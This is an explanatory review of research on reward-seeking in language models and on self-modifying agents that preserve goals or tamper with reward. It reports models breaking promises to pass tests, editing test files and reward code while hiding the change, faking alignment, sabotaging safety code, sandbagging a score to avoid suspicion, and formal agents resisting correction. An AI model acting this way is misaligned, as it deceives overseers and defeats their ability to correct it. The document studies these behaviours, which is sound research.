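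On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the first checkpoint and the last, whichever authority opposed the grader. Gaps between the other authorities changed much less, so it is unlikely that the later checkpoints had simply become more responsive to authorities in general. But the results varied a good deal between tasks. The table gives the estimated probability that the gap grew.

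| Tasks | Grader against users | Grader against leadership | Grader against European law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python problems | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Coding after a promise to a supervisor | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Coding combined with a moral dilemma | 0.171 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| Programming exercises for an agent | 0.658 | 0.806 | 0.598 |
| Average of all 14 sets | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

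The gap between grader and users probably shrank for the moral dilemmas. There was no clear change in the agent exercises, and Højmark and colleagues don't know why. In those exercises, the model may seek reward less, or it may not recall the documents.

Højmark and colleagues also tested whether the effect extends to honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will never use a certain file-editing tool, and then finds that it can't finish the work without that tool. They finetuned one copy of each checkpoint to believe that the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and another copy to believe the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

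| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | About 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | About 68 |

The late checkpoint already broke promises about 87% of the time before it was finetuned on the documents, and believing that the grader rewards completion barely changed that rate. The other copy changed much more, mostly keeping its promises once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. If developers had tested only that copy, they might well have concluded that the model was honest. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model suffers bad consequences unless it falsifies a report to regulators.

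In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalls that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a serious failure. It then reasons that the grader runs unit tests, which would fail if it gave up, so it makes the promise and breaks it. Højmark and colleagues chose this example because it is so clear. In another of their examples, the model recalls that the grader prefers single quotes but does not mention that the leadership prefers double quotes. If it thought of only the grader's preference, it did not knowingly side with the grader against its developers. Some of the measured gap may therefore reflect which authority the model thinks of during a coding task. That would still be sensitivity to the grader, but it is less worrying than a deliberate choice.

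The late checkpoint also mentioned the documents more often in its reasoning than the early one. Højmark and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the runs in which the model recalled at least one authority's preference correctly and none incorrectly. The average gap still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 for each pairing with the grader. This check is limited because, on ten of the 14 sets of tasks, it kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's runs.

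Another possible explanation is that the late checkpoint had become a better programmer, and graders are more closely associated with programming than users or company leaders are. Setting the grader against the official Python style guide would test this, but nobody has done it yet. The results on honesty make this explanation less likely, since breaking a promise is not a matter of coding style.

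All of this evidence comes from a single training run of one model family, mostly on short tasks. Højmark and colleagues also had to revise the documents and the finetuning many times before the method worked reliably. A small gap in a new model could therefore mean either that it doesn't seek reward or that the documents didn't implant the belief. Future models may also notice an implanted belief and hide how they would otherwise have acted.

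### Ignoring the user for a stray hint

*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a simpler experiment on the o3 checkpoints that needs no finetuning. The prompts contain an instruction to give one kind of number and a stray field suggesting that a different kind will earn the reward. In a similar test by Højmark and colleagues, a user asks for a random odd number, a block of metadata mentions a grader that rewards even numbers, and a late checkpoint answers 4.

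The late checkpoint followed such hints more often than the early one or the released o3. It even decoded a hint written in Brainfuck, a programming language that is very hard to read. It still followed hints in some runs where the prompt described this as misaligned, and in some where the prompt warned that people would review its reasoning. In several of the runs with that warning, it concluded that the warning was a bluff.

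A model given this kind of prompt may treat the hint as a puzzle that someone wants it to solve, a problem the contrastive method avoids. The experiment's main contribution is a comparison with the released o3, which had been through safety training. That model followed the hints less often, possibly because its aims had improved or because it had become better at recognising traps.

### What learning to cheat does to a model

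Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. Redwood had rewarded them for code that passed unit tests, regardless of how it passed them, and both had learned to edit the test files. By the definitions given earlier, editing those files is tampering with the implemented reward function.

On comprehensions in short Python problems, the average grader gap for gpt-oss-120b rose from 33 points before this training to 86 after it, while the gap for Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, rose only from 2 to 15. These figures fit Redwood's independent impression that the training had a deeper effect on gpt-oss-120b. The invented documents never mention test files, so training that rewarded one kind of cheating had evidently made the model more sensitive to what the grader rewards in general, even in trivial choices such as how to build a list.

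In an older paper, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) tested whether small forms of cheating could lead to tampering that nobody had rewarded. They trained an Anthropic model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways. It began by flattering users about their political views and went on to alter a checklist so that unfinished work appeared complete. The researchers then gave it access to a copy of the code that computed its reward. The model rewrote that code in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 1 in 730, and in 7 of them it also altered the tests that would have revealed the change. A model that had not been trained on these tasks never tampered with the code in 100,000 trials.

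The comparison shows that learning to game simpler tasks can lead to reward tampering. But tampering was very rare, even though the researchers had designed the series of tasks to lead the model to it, and Turner counts the result as support for his forecast. Two years later, the result is mainly of historical interest because current models are far more capable and have had much more reinforcement learning.

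In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) taught a model some ways of cheating on coding tasks and then trained it in real coding environments where those cheats worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to behave badly in ways that nobody had rewarded. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage code for safety research. When the researchers told the model in its training instructions that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat but showed much less of this other behaviour. The other behaviour therefore seems to come partly from how the model interprets cheating, and not just from the habit of cheating. Højmark and colleagues call such instructions a partial remedy, since they can still have unwanted effects in other situations.

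The o3 run did not follow this pattern. In a March 2026 post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that o3 reasoned more and more about how its environments were rewarded, graded or monitored as training went on. They gave it some of the tests MacDiarmid and colleagues had used and found no misaligned behaviour. They also observed very little successful cheating during that part of the training.

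The o3 checkpoints became more sensitive to the grader while exploiting grading mistakes rarely seems to have earned them reward. This complicates the argument that such mistakes push a model towards reward-seeking. A few undetected exploits might have been enough to have this effect, or working out what a grader rewards may help a model even when the grading is accurate.

### Grader awareness inside Claude

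Højmark and colleagues collect several reports of models from other developers, released in 2026, that also think about their graders. Early snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check, and Anthropic's monitoring of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes in which neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. Claude Mythos Preview once gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then handed in a deliberately imperfect solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". An agent that cared only about its immediate score would have handed in a perfect solution, so the model evidently also considered how its result would look to a reviewer.

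Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two releases of the same underlying model, gives the most detailed account. Anthropic used a tool that translates the network's internal activity into short English descriptions. It applied the tool to 50 random points in each training transcript and looked for descriptions that mentioned a grader. Most were harmless and only noted that a grader existed. Some, which Anthropic calls exploitative, described the model considering how the grader would interpret its actions. These came almost entirely from coding environments that Anthropic had classed as high-risk for "grader hacking", in which a model exploits another model that grades it. Both kinds became more common during training.

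To test whether this awareness affects behaviour, Anthropic ran the model again while suppressing the pattern of internal activity associated with graders. The model then less often presented minor decisions as judgement calls, drew attention to its own good conduct, or announced that it was following the user's instructions, all of which its graders seem to have encouraged. Its reward for behaviour also fell, though the overall content of its solutions changed little.

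Finetuning on invented documents changes what a model thinks its grader wants, whereas suppression makes it think about the grader less. It is useful that both affected behaviour, since they work so differently. However, Anthropic found only changes in presentation and no large increase in misaligned behaviour. The translation tool sometimes produces fabricated output, but a second way of measuring the internal activity broadly agreed with it. Anthropic tested a version of the model that differs in important ways from the one it released.

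Grader awareness was low in transcripts from Anthropic's own everyday use, so habits that depend on it may not carry over to ordinary work. But grader awareness can't fully explain differences in behavior between training and ordinary work. When Anthropic made its training prompts look more like real use, the three habits became much less common, but awareness fell only slightly.

### A goal, a habit or a means to something else

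These experiments show that beliefs about graders influence what some models do, but provide much less evidence about why. Højmark and colleagues deliberately define reward-seeking to cover both a model that values approval for its own sake and one that seeks approval to avoid being changed or to gain influence later.

The least worrying explanation is that training leaves behind fixed habits. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit". Many everyday faults look like reflexes. For example, a model may keep overstating its success even after the user explains that this is unwelcome and the model agrees, although doing so is unlikely to please anyone. The contrastive results are hard to explain this way, because no fixed habit would make one copy of a model prefer single quotes and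 the other double quotes, each in line with its own grader. Nostalgebraist accepts those results and thinks that both reflexes and reward-pursuit occur, which seems right.

A second explanation is that the model aims to solve the task but counts it as solved whenever the scoring accepts the result. This fits nearly everything o3 did. In coding environments, success normally means passing the tests, and a model with this understanding would break a promise in order to pass. It would also adopt the grader's preferred quotes if it expected them to count towards the result. It might overwrite a timer, as the released o3 did in METR's evaluation, because that makes the task count as done. It would have no reason to look for the number its training process stores or to seek reward when it had no task. Of the explanations that involve a flexible aim, this one assumes the least, and it's probably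 the best account of the o3 checkpoints.

If the model's goal were reward itself, it would behave the same way in all these tests, because none of them let it raise its reward without doing something the grader would approve. To separate the two explanations, researchers could let a model finish its work, receive its score and then find a way to change the recorded number. A model whose only goal was to solve the task as scored would not change it.

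It is even harder to rule out that the model seeks approval as a means to some further goal, because a model with such a goal has just as much reason to think about its grader. In the discussion of *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, one commenter argues that a model with long-term plans would not give itself away by following such an obvious hint. The author replies that the late checkpoint had no safety training, so it had no particular reason to expect bad consequences from misbehaving. Asking the model about its motives doesn't help, because it reasons at length about what the questioner wants to hear. The author concludes that "we can't tell what it is", but doubts that this model was capable enough to pursue a hidden long-term goal coherently.

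Turner's forecast sets a stricter standard than Højmark and colleagues' definition. It has three conditions, and so far the evidence for each comes from different models.

- **It reliably chooses reward over the task.** The late o3 checkpoint came close in one case. When it believed that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted completion, it kept its promise in 91% of runs, above Turner's threshold of 70%, and so gave up the task. But the documents may also have made honesty more prominent in its thinking, and one test is not the variety of tasks that Turner asks for.
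- **The behaviour comes from standard training.** The o3 checkpoints had ordinary reinforcement learning, although researchers added the beliefs about graders afterwards. Denison and colleagues' model had a series of tasks that they had designed to encourage gaming.
- **It tries to influence the reward signal itself.** Redwood's models edited their tests, but their training had rewarded exactly that. Denison and colleagues' model rewrote its reward code without ever having been rewarded for it, but did so in only about 1 trial in 730.

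Turner also forecast that even a system that met all three conditions might only be acting out what it had read about AI systems that chase reward. To rule this out, he would want the same result in a model whose training text contained nothing about AI, or in one from which researchers had reliably removed this stereotype, or a credible analysis showing that reinforcement learning alone was responsible. The experiments on o3 cannot settle the question, because o3 had learned about graders and rewards from text before its reinforcement learning began.

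## Three ways an agent can judge a change to itself

An agent can raise its score by acting on the world, on the scorer or on the scorer's inputs. An agent that can edit itself can also change what it counts as a good result. For example, a chess program with this ability could keep losing games and adopt a goal that losing satisfies. Whether it would do so depends largely on whether it judges the edit by its current goal or by the goal it would have afterwards.

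Formal work on this question represents a goal as a utility function, a rule inside the agent that assigns a number to each possible course of events. The agent uses its utility function to choose between plans, whereas the implemented reward function computes the score the agent receives. For an agent that simply maximises reward, the utility of a step is the reward it observes at that step.

### The argument for goal preservation

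In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect their utility functions from modification unless designers counteract this drive. Suppose an agent that loves books could adopt the goal of burning them. If it foresees that its future self would then work against what it now wants, it has a reason to refuse. That reason comes entirely from its present goal and requires no separate instinct for self-preservation. Omohundro (2009) makes the same point in *AGI-08 Talk*: an agent does best by its present utility function if it goes on pursuing that function and doesn't switch to a different one.

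Omohundro allows three exceptions. A goal might refer to the agent's own utility function, as in "maximise the time for which my stored utility function has the value zero". A utility function might take up so much memory that it is worth deleting a part the agent never expects to use. Or an agent might add a desire for revenge and show it to a rival, so that the rival believes the agent's threat to retaliate. He considers the first two unlikely in practice and the third more interesting.

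He also thinks locking away a capable system's code is a hopeless way to stop it from editing itself. If an edit would help with its goal, the system will look for a way past the lock. Designers could give it an aversion to changing its own code, but it might then build a second program to do the work, or add a new layer of software over the old one. If he is right, it matters a great deal which edits an agent would want to make.

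Omohundro's argument is informal. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow examines the idea using decision theory and finds partial support for it. Even if an agent's basic desires are chosen at random, rationality biases it towards choices that preserve those desires. This bias is a weaker result than the drive Omohundro expects in almost every advanced system.

### A machine that must prove each rewrite useful

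Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a theoretical design that builds Omohundro's condition into the agent. The machine starts with two programs. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning method. The other searches for proofs about the machine itself, starting from axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, its utility function and what its designers know about the environment. The machine may rewrite any of its software, including the proof searcher, but only after it has proved that

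utility of switching to the new code now > utility of keeping the present code.

The right-hand side includes everything the present code might do later, such as finding a better rewrite. Suppose a new program would be worth 6.2, but the searcher would soon find another worth 6.7, even after subtracting the reward lost by waiting. Keeping the present code is then worth at least 6.7, so the machine can't prove that it should switch now. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine carries out is better than waiting for an alternative, provided the machine's axioms are consistent. The proof also covers later rewrites, because the value of the new code depends on what that code later changes.

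The machine can replace even its utility function, but only if it proves that the replacement is better according to the old one. A switch to burning books would fail this test for the book-loving agent.

The design is safe in this respect because it is extremely cautious. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic cannot prove some true statements, so the machine has to pass up some useful rewrites. With limited time and memory, it passes up many more.

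### Editing the policy and editing the goal

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) expressed Omohundro's argument mathematically in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and looked for cases where it fails. In their model, every action combines an ordinary move in the world, mₜ, with an edit that takes effect at the next step.

With policy modification, the agent chooses its next policy directly:

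aₜ = (mₜ, πₜ₊₁).

With utility modification, it chooses its next utility function, and its later behaviour changes to suit:

aₜ = (mₜ, uₜ₊₁).

An agent that does not modify itself chooses the policy or utility function it already has. Self-modification can be deliberate, as when a robot plugs itself into a computer terminal to patch its code. It can also be accidental, as when a Mars rover drives into a rock and damages its computer, which changes its future policy.

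A policy in this model takes the agent's whole history into account, so ordinary learning doesn't count as policy modification. For example, "Play the opening that has won most often so far" is a single policy, even though the moves it recommends change with experience.

The two kinds of edit are closely related, because an agent can change its behaviour in almost any way by adopting a utility function that assigns maximum utility only to the new behaviour. But a new utility function may also change how the agent scores the future, which matters for only one type of agent.

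The model deliberately exaggerates what real agents can do by letting the agent make any edit at any step. If an agent declines harmful edits when every edit is available, it will also decline them when only a few are.

### Three value functions

The agent chooses an action by estimating the total utility that will follow. Each step has a utility between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ again gives later steps less weight. Let hₖ be everything that has happened up to step k, apart from the edits. Everitt and colleagues define three ways to calculate the total.

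A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that point:

Q_hedonistic = E[uₜ₊₁(hₜ) + γuₜ₊₂(hₜ₊₁) + γ²uₜ₊₃(hₜ₊₂) + … | present policy continues].

An ignorant agent judges every step by its present utility function, but predicts its later moves as if its present policy would continue whatever it edits:

Q_ignorant = E[uₜ(hₜ) + γuₜ(hₜ₊₁) + γ²uₜ(hₜ₊₂) + … | present policy continues].

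A realistic agent also uses its present utility function throughout, but predicts its later moves from the policy it will actually have:

Q_realistic = E[uₜ(hₜ) + γuₜ(hₜ₊₁) + γ²uₜ(hₜ₊₂) + … | edited policy takes over].

The hedonistic formula also uses the agent's present policy to predict its later actions, but this isn't what makes the agent hedonistic. Everitt and colleagues point out that such an agent would still edit its goal if it foresaw how the edit would change its behaviour.

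An agent can be intelligent and still "ignorant" in this sense. Its world model might correctly represent what an edit would do to it, while the formula that ranks its plans doesn't use that information. Designers who treat the agent and its environment as separate, as textbooks usually do, will typically build an ignorant agent. Those who have the agent maximise whatever its utility function returns at each step risk building a hedonistic one.

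### A chess agent with a bug to exploit

Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. Its utility at each step is the reward it receives, which depends on whether its move was legal and whether anyone has just won. The designers want it to find good moves, but it discovers a bug. Typing a certain command instead of a move changes its utility function to one that always returns 1.

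We can compare how the three agents would respond using invented numbers. Let γ be 0.9, so a utility of 1 at every step adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Good play gets 0.6 a step, for a total of 6. After the edit, every move is equally good by the new utility function, so the agent plays carelessly and gets 0.1 a step by the original function. To keep the sums simple, suppose the agent can still make one good move in the same step as the edit.

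The hedonistic agent uses the new function to score every step after the edit. Each step counts as 1, so editing is worth 10 and playing on is worth 6.

The ignorant agent scores the future with its original function and expects to keep playing well, so the score is 6 whether or not it makes the edit.

The realistic agent expects to play worse if it changes its utility function. It would earn 0.6 in the current step and 0.1 in every later one, which comes to 0.6 + 0.9 × (0.1 × 10) = 1.5. Continuing to play without the change is worth 6, so the agent leaves its utility function alone.

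| Agent | Value of editing | Value of not editing | Choice | Result by the original goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 10 | 6 | Edits | 1.5 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either | 1.5 or 6 |
| Realistic | 1.5 | 6 | Doesn't edit | 6 |

The ignorant agent's indifference is dangerous because a small gain in reward can lead it to choose a harmful change. Suppose the Mars rover can take a short cut over a rock that will damage its computer. The short cut earns 0.65 in this step instead of 0.6, but the damaged rover will earn only 0.1 a step afterwards. An ignorant rover values the short cut at 0.65 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.05 and takes it, although the true value is 1.55.

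A realistic agent accepts some edits. If it could go one step without reward to install a better search method, and then earn 0.7 a step, the edit would be worth 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 and the agent would make it. If the new method earned only 0.65 a step, the edit would be worth 5.85 and the agent would reject it. Designers could instead write a penalty for all self-modification into the utility function, but this would also discourage useful edits. Everitt and colleagues think it would be hard to write a penalty that spared the useful ones.

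### The three theorems

The first theorem is that a policy of always choosing the utility function "always 1" is optimal for the hedonistic agent, whatever else the agent does in the world. Utility can't exceed 1 at any step, and this policy gets 1 at every step, so no other policy can do better.

The theorem doesn't show what a hedonistic agent would do after the edit. Everitt and colleagues worry most about a "survival agent" that cares only about staying in its satisfied state and so could be hard to stop. They also mention a milder outcome, in which the agent doesn't care whether anyone switches it off. This indifference is plausible if the new function returns 1 in every situation, even after someone has restored the old goal.

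The second theorem is that an ignorant agent gives the same value to two policies that make the same moves and differ only in one edit. The edit could affect the calculation only through the agent's later moves, its observations or its utilities. The ignorant agent's formula uses the present policy for the later moves, and by assumption observations and utilities don't depend on edits. An optimal policy for this agent may therefore include any edit, even a disastrous one.

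The third theorem says that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will make choices that are just as good by the original utility function. In symbols, for every history h that actually arises,

Q_realistic(h, πₜ(h)) = Q_realistic(h, π₁(h)),

where the original utility function u₁ does the judging on both sides.

The proof goes one step at a time. By assumption, the first policy makes the best available choices. Suppose the policy at step t does too. Installing a successor that would choose badly after some observation would lower the expected total, because the agent's beliefs give every observation some chance of occurring. Keeping the current policy would not lower it, so the policy at step t won't install the bad successor. The policy at step t + 1 therefore also makes the best available choices, and the same reasoning applies to each later step.

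The theorem covers only situations the agent can reach by following its policy. A chess agent that always opens with the king's pawn might adopt a successor that plays terribly after any other opening. This does no harm as long as the agent keeps opening with the king's pawn.

Everitt and colleagues admit that the realistic agent's good performance is "nearly tautological", since its value function is a forecast of how well it will do by its original goal. The theorem is still useful because it shows that goal preservation depends separately on whether an agent judges the future by its present goal and whether it foresees what an edit will do to its behaviour. The hedonistic agent doesn't do the first and the ignorant agent doesn't do the second, whereas Omohundro's argument assumes an agent that does both.

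### What Hibbard had already proved

Hibbard (2012) proved an earlier version of the third theorem in *Model-based Utility Functions*. His agent chooses a move and a successor policy together, and values each policy by the utility of what its successors will do. He showed that the agent never has to replace its policy. A strictly better successor would have to make a strictly better choice than the original policy at some point. But the original policy, by definition, always makes the best choice, so no such successor exists.

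Hibbard assumes that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement. This lets him conclude that the agent never changes its policy, not just that it never has to. The assumption seems reasonable, since an edit takes effort and switching to an equally good policy gains nothing. Schmidhuber's main design has the same requirement.

But the proposition also holds for an ignorant agent. In the chess example, such an agent values editing and not editing equally at 6, so under Hibbard's rule it would stay as it is. The rule about ties protects it even though its forecast is badly wrong. An agent that breaks ties at random could make the edit at any time. The rule doesn't apply to the rover, because the rover gains 0.05 from its short cut and so doesn't face a tie.

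Everitt and colleagues drop the rule and show that a realistic agent will still make only harmless edits, however it breaks ties, because two options that tie in a correct forecast really are equally good. Hibbard proved that at least one optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified, whereas the later theorem covers every optimal policy. The later result is more relevant to safety because designers can't choose which optimal policy an agent ends up with. Schmidhuber also describes a looser Gödel machine that accepts any rewrite it can prove is no worse, and a similar guarantee holds for it.

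### When the assumptions fail

The third theorem assumes that the agent's first policy is exactly optimal, and the proof extends this property from one step to the next. The guarantee doesn't cover an agent that makes small errors in its choices, and errors in how it edits itself could build up.

It also assumes that the agent knows what each edit will do. Everitt and colleagues say an important next step is to have the agent learn the consequences instead. Existing systems usually have only limited evidence about them. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) gives the example of a coding agent that keeps editing a program until the visible tests pass. Systems that revise their own prompts, tools or learning rules can similarly keep a change because it scored well on a small sample. With enough attempts, some useless change will probably score well by luck. The paper examines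 when repeated edits of this kind leave a system able to generalise from its data, and when they make it too flexible to do so. A Gödel machine avoids the problem by requiring proof that a change is beneficial before making it, but such proofs are rarely available for real improvements.

The third assumption is that edits affect the world only by changing what the agent does. The agent's observations and utilities cannot depend directly on the edits. This rules out developers who inspect the agent's code and treat the agent differently after a change. It also rules out Omohundro's exception about revenge, which depends on a rival seeing the new utility function and responding to it.

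The gain from that exception can be large. Suppose a rival takes half of the chess agent's earnings, leaving it 0.3 a step, or 3 in total. If the agent visibly adds a desire for costly revenge, the rival backs off from the next step onwards, and the total rises to 0.3 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.7 by the agent's original goal. A realistic agent with correct beliefs about the rival would therefore change its own utility function, because the change scores higher by its present goal. The other two exceptions also fall outside the model, since one involves a utility that depends on the edit and the other involves memory costs, which the model ignores.

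So outside these assumptions, a realistic agent may well change its goal, but it still judges each change by the goal it has at the time.

### Does rationality require a realistic agent?

The theorems describe what each agent would do, but they don't establish that a rational agent has to be realistic. In the 2025 philosophy paper *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler argue that it doesn't. They accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, but claim that an agent that drops its goal isn't irrational, because it never fails to pursue a goal while it has that goal.

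In an online discussion of the paper, a critic simplifies one of its examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, but she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She doesn't press it. She paints on the first day, while she has the goal, and leaves the wall unfinished on the second, when she no longer wants it blue. The critic replies that she goes wrong when she decides not to press the button, because she still has the goal then and knows that her choice will prevent her from achieving it.

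The critic expects Marian to be a realistic agent in the sense used above. If a finished wall is worth 1 to her on the first day and an unfinished one is worth 0, she should press the button. She would be indifferent only if failures didn't count after she lost the goal. Another commenter notes that this looks like the hedonistic agent. One of the authors disagrees because they claim only that nothing forbids an agent from dropping its goal, not that it would want to or would get any satisfaction from doing so.

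This middle position is hard to turn into a decision rule. Suppose Marian counts only failures at goals she still has when the failure happens. If she is certain to finish the wall, neither keeping the goal nor dropping it leads to a failure, so she is indifferent. But if there is any chance that the paint will run out, only keeping the goal risks a failure. She would then prefer to drop it, as a hedonistic agent does.

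The paper still makes a fair point against the broadest form of Omohundro's claim. Having a goal isn't enough to make an agent preserve it, because that also depends on how the agent evaluates the future. In the same discussion, a commenter gives two other reasons to expect realistic agents: people are roughly like this, and nobody has a good plan for building very useful AI systems that aren't. The author finds this plausible but points out that it is a prediction about the systems people will build, not a claim about every rational agent.

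### A protected goal can still be a goal to tamper

The third theorem's most important limitation is that it protects whatever utility function the agent starts with. In the chess example, that function is the reward the agent observes. Everitt and colleagues warn in a footnote that their result doesn't stop the agent from modifying the chess program so that it reports high rewards for lost games. That would change the input to the utility function but not the function itself.

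Suppose the agent can alter the program in one step and then observes a reward of 1 in every later step. Altering the program is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.6 by the agent's present goal. A second realistic agent also earns 0.6 a step from good play, but its utility depends on the actual position on the board, so it would gain nothing from the false reports.

| Goal of the realistic agent | Change the goal to "always 1" | Make the reported reward always 1 | Play on |
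|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise observed reward | 1.5 | 9.6 | 6 |
| Reach good positions on the board | 1.5 | 6 at most | 6 |

Both agents refuse to change their goals, and for the same reason. The first still tampers with the program, because it correctly foresees the consequences and judges that tampering best serves its present goal.

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, a companion paper, set out the difference for an agent that takes a single action a, which leads to a state s and an observed reward r:

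V_reward(a) = Σ P(s | a) P(r | s) r

V_utility(a) = Σ P(s | a) u(s)

The first sum runs over states and rewards, but the second runs only over states, so an agent that uses the second formula has no reason to raise the observed reward for its own sake. Everitt and Hutter compare the two agents to people who are offered a machine that would give them the most pleasant delusions for the rest of their lives. Only the agent that maximises reward would get in. The drawback of the second agent is that someone has to write down u, usually in terms of the agent's own internal picture of the world. This may be very hard if that picture is a neural network nobody can read, or if the task is as vague as making people happy.

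In the second half of his original claim, Omohundro said that almost all systems will also guard against corruption of the systems that measure their utility. This half is much less general than the first. His example is a chess robot that counts its wins in an internal register. If its goal is to win games, a false count would only mislead it, so it has a reason to keep the register accurate. If its goal is to maximize the number in the register, it can stop playing and add to the number directly.

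The Gödel machine has the same weakness, because its typical utility function is the expected sum of the rewards it receives as input. Schmidhuber mentions environments in which the machine could maximise reward by repeating one action that stimulates its pleasure centre. He calls these environments uninteresting and says the machine might then delete most of its own software, including the proof searcher. An environment with an unprotected reward channel is one such environment. The machine could prove that deleting the software was useful, and its utility function would remain as its designers wrote it.

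Goal preservation can make matters worse. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes that an agent that plans to tamper has reasons to avoid shutdown and hide its plans. Such an agent also has a reason to keep the goal that makes tampering attractive. Suppose the designers of the chess agent offered to replace "maximise observed reward" with "reach good positions on the board". The agent would expect an observed reward of 0.6 a step after the change, for a total of 6. It would expect a total of 9.6 if it kept its goal and altered the program, so a realistic agent would reject the better goal.

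## How self-modification can fix or worsen a wrong goal

The theorem about realistic agents assumes that the agent always makes the best choice, and under that assumption the agent keeps whatever goal it starts with, even a wrong one. A real agent will probably make some mistakes and start with a goal that is at least slightly wrong. Self-modification can then do harm. The agent may find its own score easier to change than the world, defend a mistaken goal, lose a good goal through a series of small errors, or change the concepts that its goal refers to.

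### A shorter route to the score

An agent that can edit itself may need fewer steps to tamper with its reward. The chess agent from earlier earns 0.6 a step from good play, for a total of 6 with a discount factor of 0.9. A constant reward of 1 would be worth 10 if it started immediately, but only 10 × 0.9ᵏ if the agent first had to work for k steps without reward. That is 9 after one step, 6.56 after four and 5.90 after five. So an agent that maximises observed reward will keep playing chess if breaking into the program that scores the games takes five steps. With the same goal, it will overwrite the reward in its own memory if that takes only one step.

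The effect of self-modification also depends on which part of itself the agent can edit. Changing the reward predictor doesn't raise the observed reward. If the predictor always forecasts 1, the agent can no longer tell good plans from bad ones, and its actual reward falls. A realistic agent that foresees this won't edit the predictor. But an agent that ranks plans by what its predictor will output after the edit would change the predictor, much as a hedonistic agent changes its goal.

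*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting) assumes that the agent controls how its reward is measured. An agent that can edit its own memory has that control, but an edit benefits the agent only if nobody soon notices and reverses it.

In *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, Herd, Read and colleagues (2018) call this kind of edit "motivation hacking". Their example is a brain implant that produces constant ecstasy, much like Everitt and Hutter's machine for pleasant delusions. People who judge the offer by their present goals have a reason to refuse it, but Herd and colleagues doubt that this reliably protects them in practice. People learn to value abstract things such as new sources of pleasure, so a future with the implant can look good even by their present standards. An agent that learned its values in a similar way might approve the edit even if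 it fully foresaw the effects.

They also suspect that predicting the consequences of every thought would be too slow. As a compromise, they suggest that the agent use quick learned estimates to decide what to think about, but predict the full consequences of any action, including editing itself, before taking it.

### Foresight that protects the wrong goal

In the gridworld with rocks and diamonds, the initial settings wrongly reward rocks, and the agent can get the settings corrected by visiting the user. Everitt and colleagues compare what different agents would do there.

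| How the agent plans | What it does | Observed reward per step | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward it will observe | Flips a parameter and gathers everything | 3 | −1 |
| Judges by its present settings and foresees how a correction would change its behaviour | Avoids the user and gathers rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Judges by its present settings but ignores how a correction would change its behaviour | Visits the user and gathers the diamond | 1 | 1 |

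The agent in the middle row is a realistic agent. If it met the user, it would later bring in the diamond and clear out the rocks because of the user's correction, which is worth −1 a step by its current settings. Gathering rocks is worth 2, so the correction would lower its total by 3 points a step. Avoiding that loss soon outweighs the detour, so the agent walks around the user. It stays off the parameter tiles for the same reason.

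The ignorant agent in the last row expects to keep gathering rocks whatever the user does, so it has no reason to avoid the user. After the correction, it pursues the corrected reward. Its bad forecast helps the designers here, although the same kind of forecast led the Mars rover to damage its computer for a small gain.

Everitt and colleagues show that a realistic agent's only reason to influence its future reward function is to preserve it, as long as changing that function matters only through the agent's later behaviour. The theorem about realistic agents needs the same assumption. It fails in the earlier case of the visible desire for revenge, and also when an agent lets the user correct it because the user's reaction reveals something useful, though the agent isn't trying to get the right goal in either case.

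A realistic agent may also resist changes that its designers built in. Everitt and colleagues (2016) point out that if learning is meant to improve an agent's initial utility function over time, the agent has a reason to modify itself so that it stops learning. It can have a similar reason to stop exploring. Suppose the chess agent earns 0.6 from its favourite moves but makes a random move, worth 0.2 on average, one time in twenty. Its average is 0.58, so by its own estimate it gains 0.02 a step by deleting the code for random moves. It may then never discover an untried opening that would have earned 0.8.

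An agent can also become hard to correct without trying to protect anything. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) warns that self-edits which improve performance now can reduce an agent's ability to learn from later feedback. It builds on the argument in *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* about systems that become too flexible to generalise. If an agent keeps adding capacity to itself, a limited number of corrections may no longer affect its behaviour in other cases. Its designers might correct fifty bad answers and find that only those fifty improve.

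### Small errors that grow

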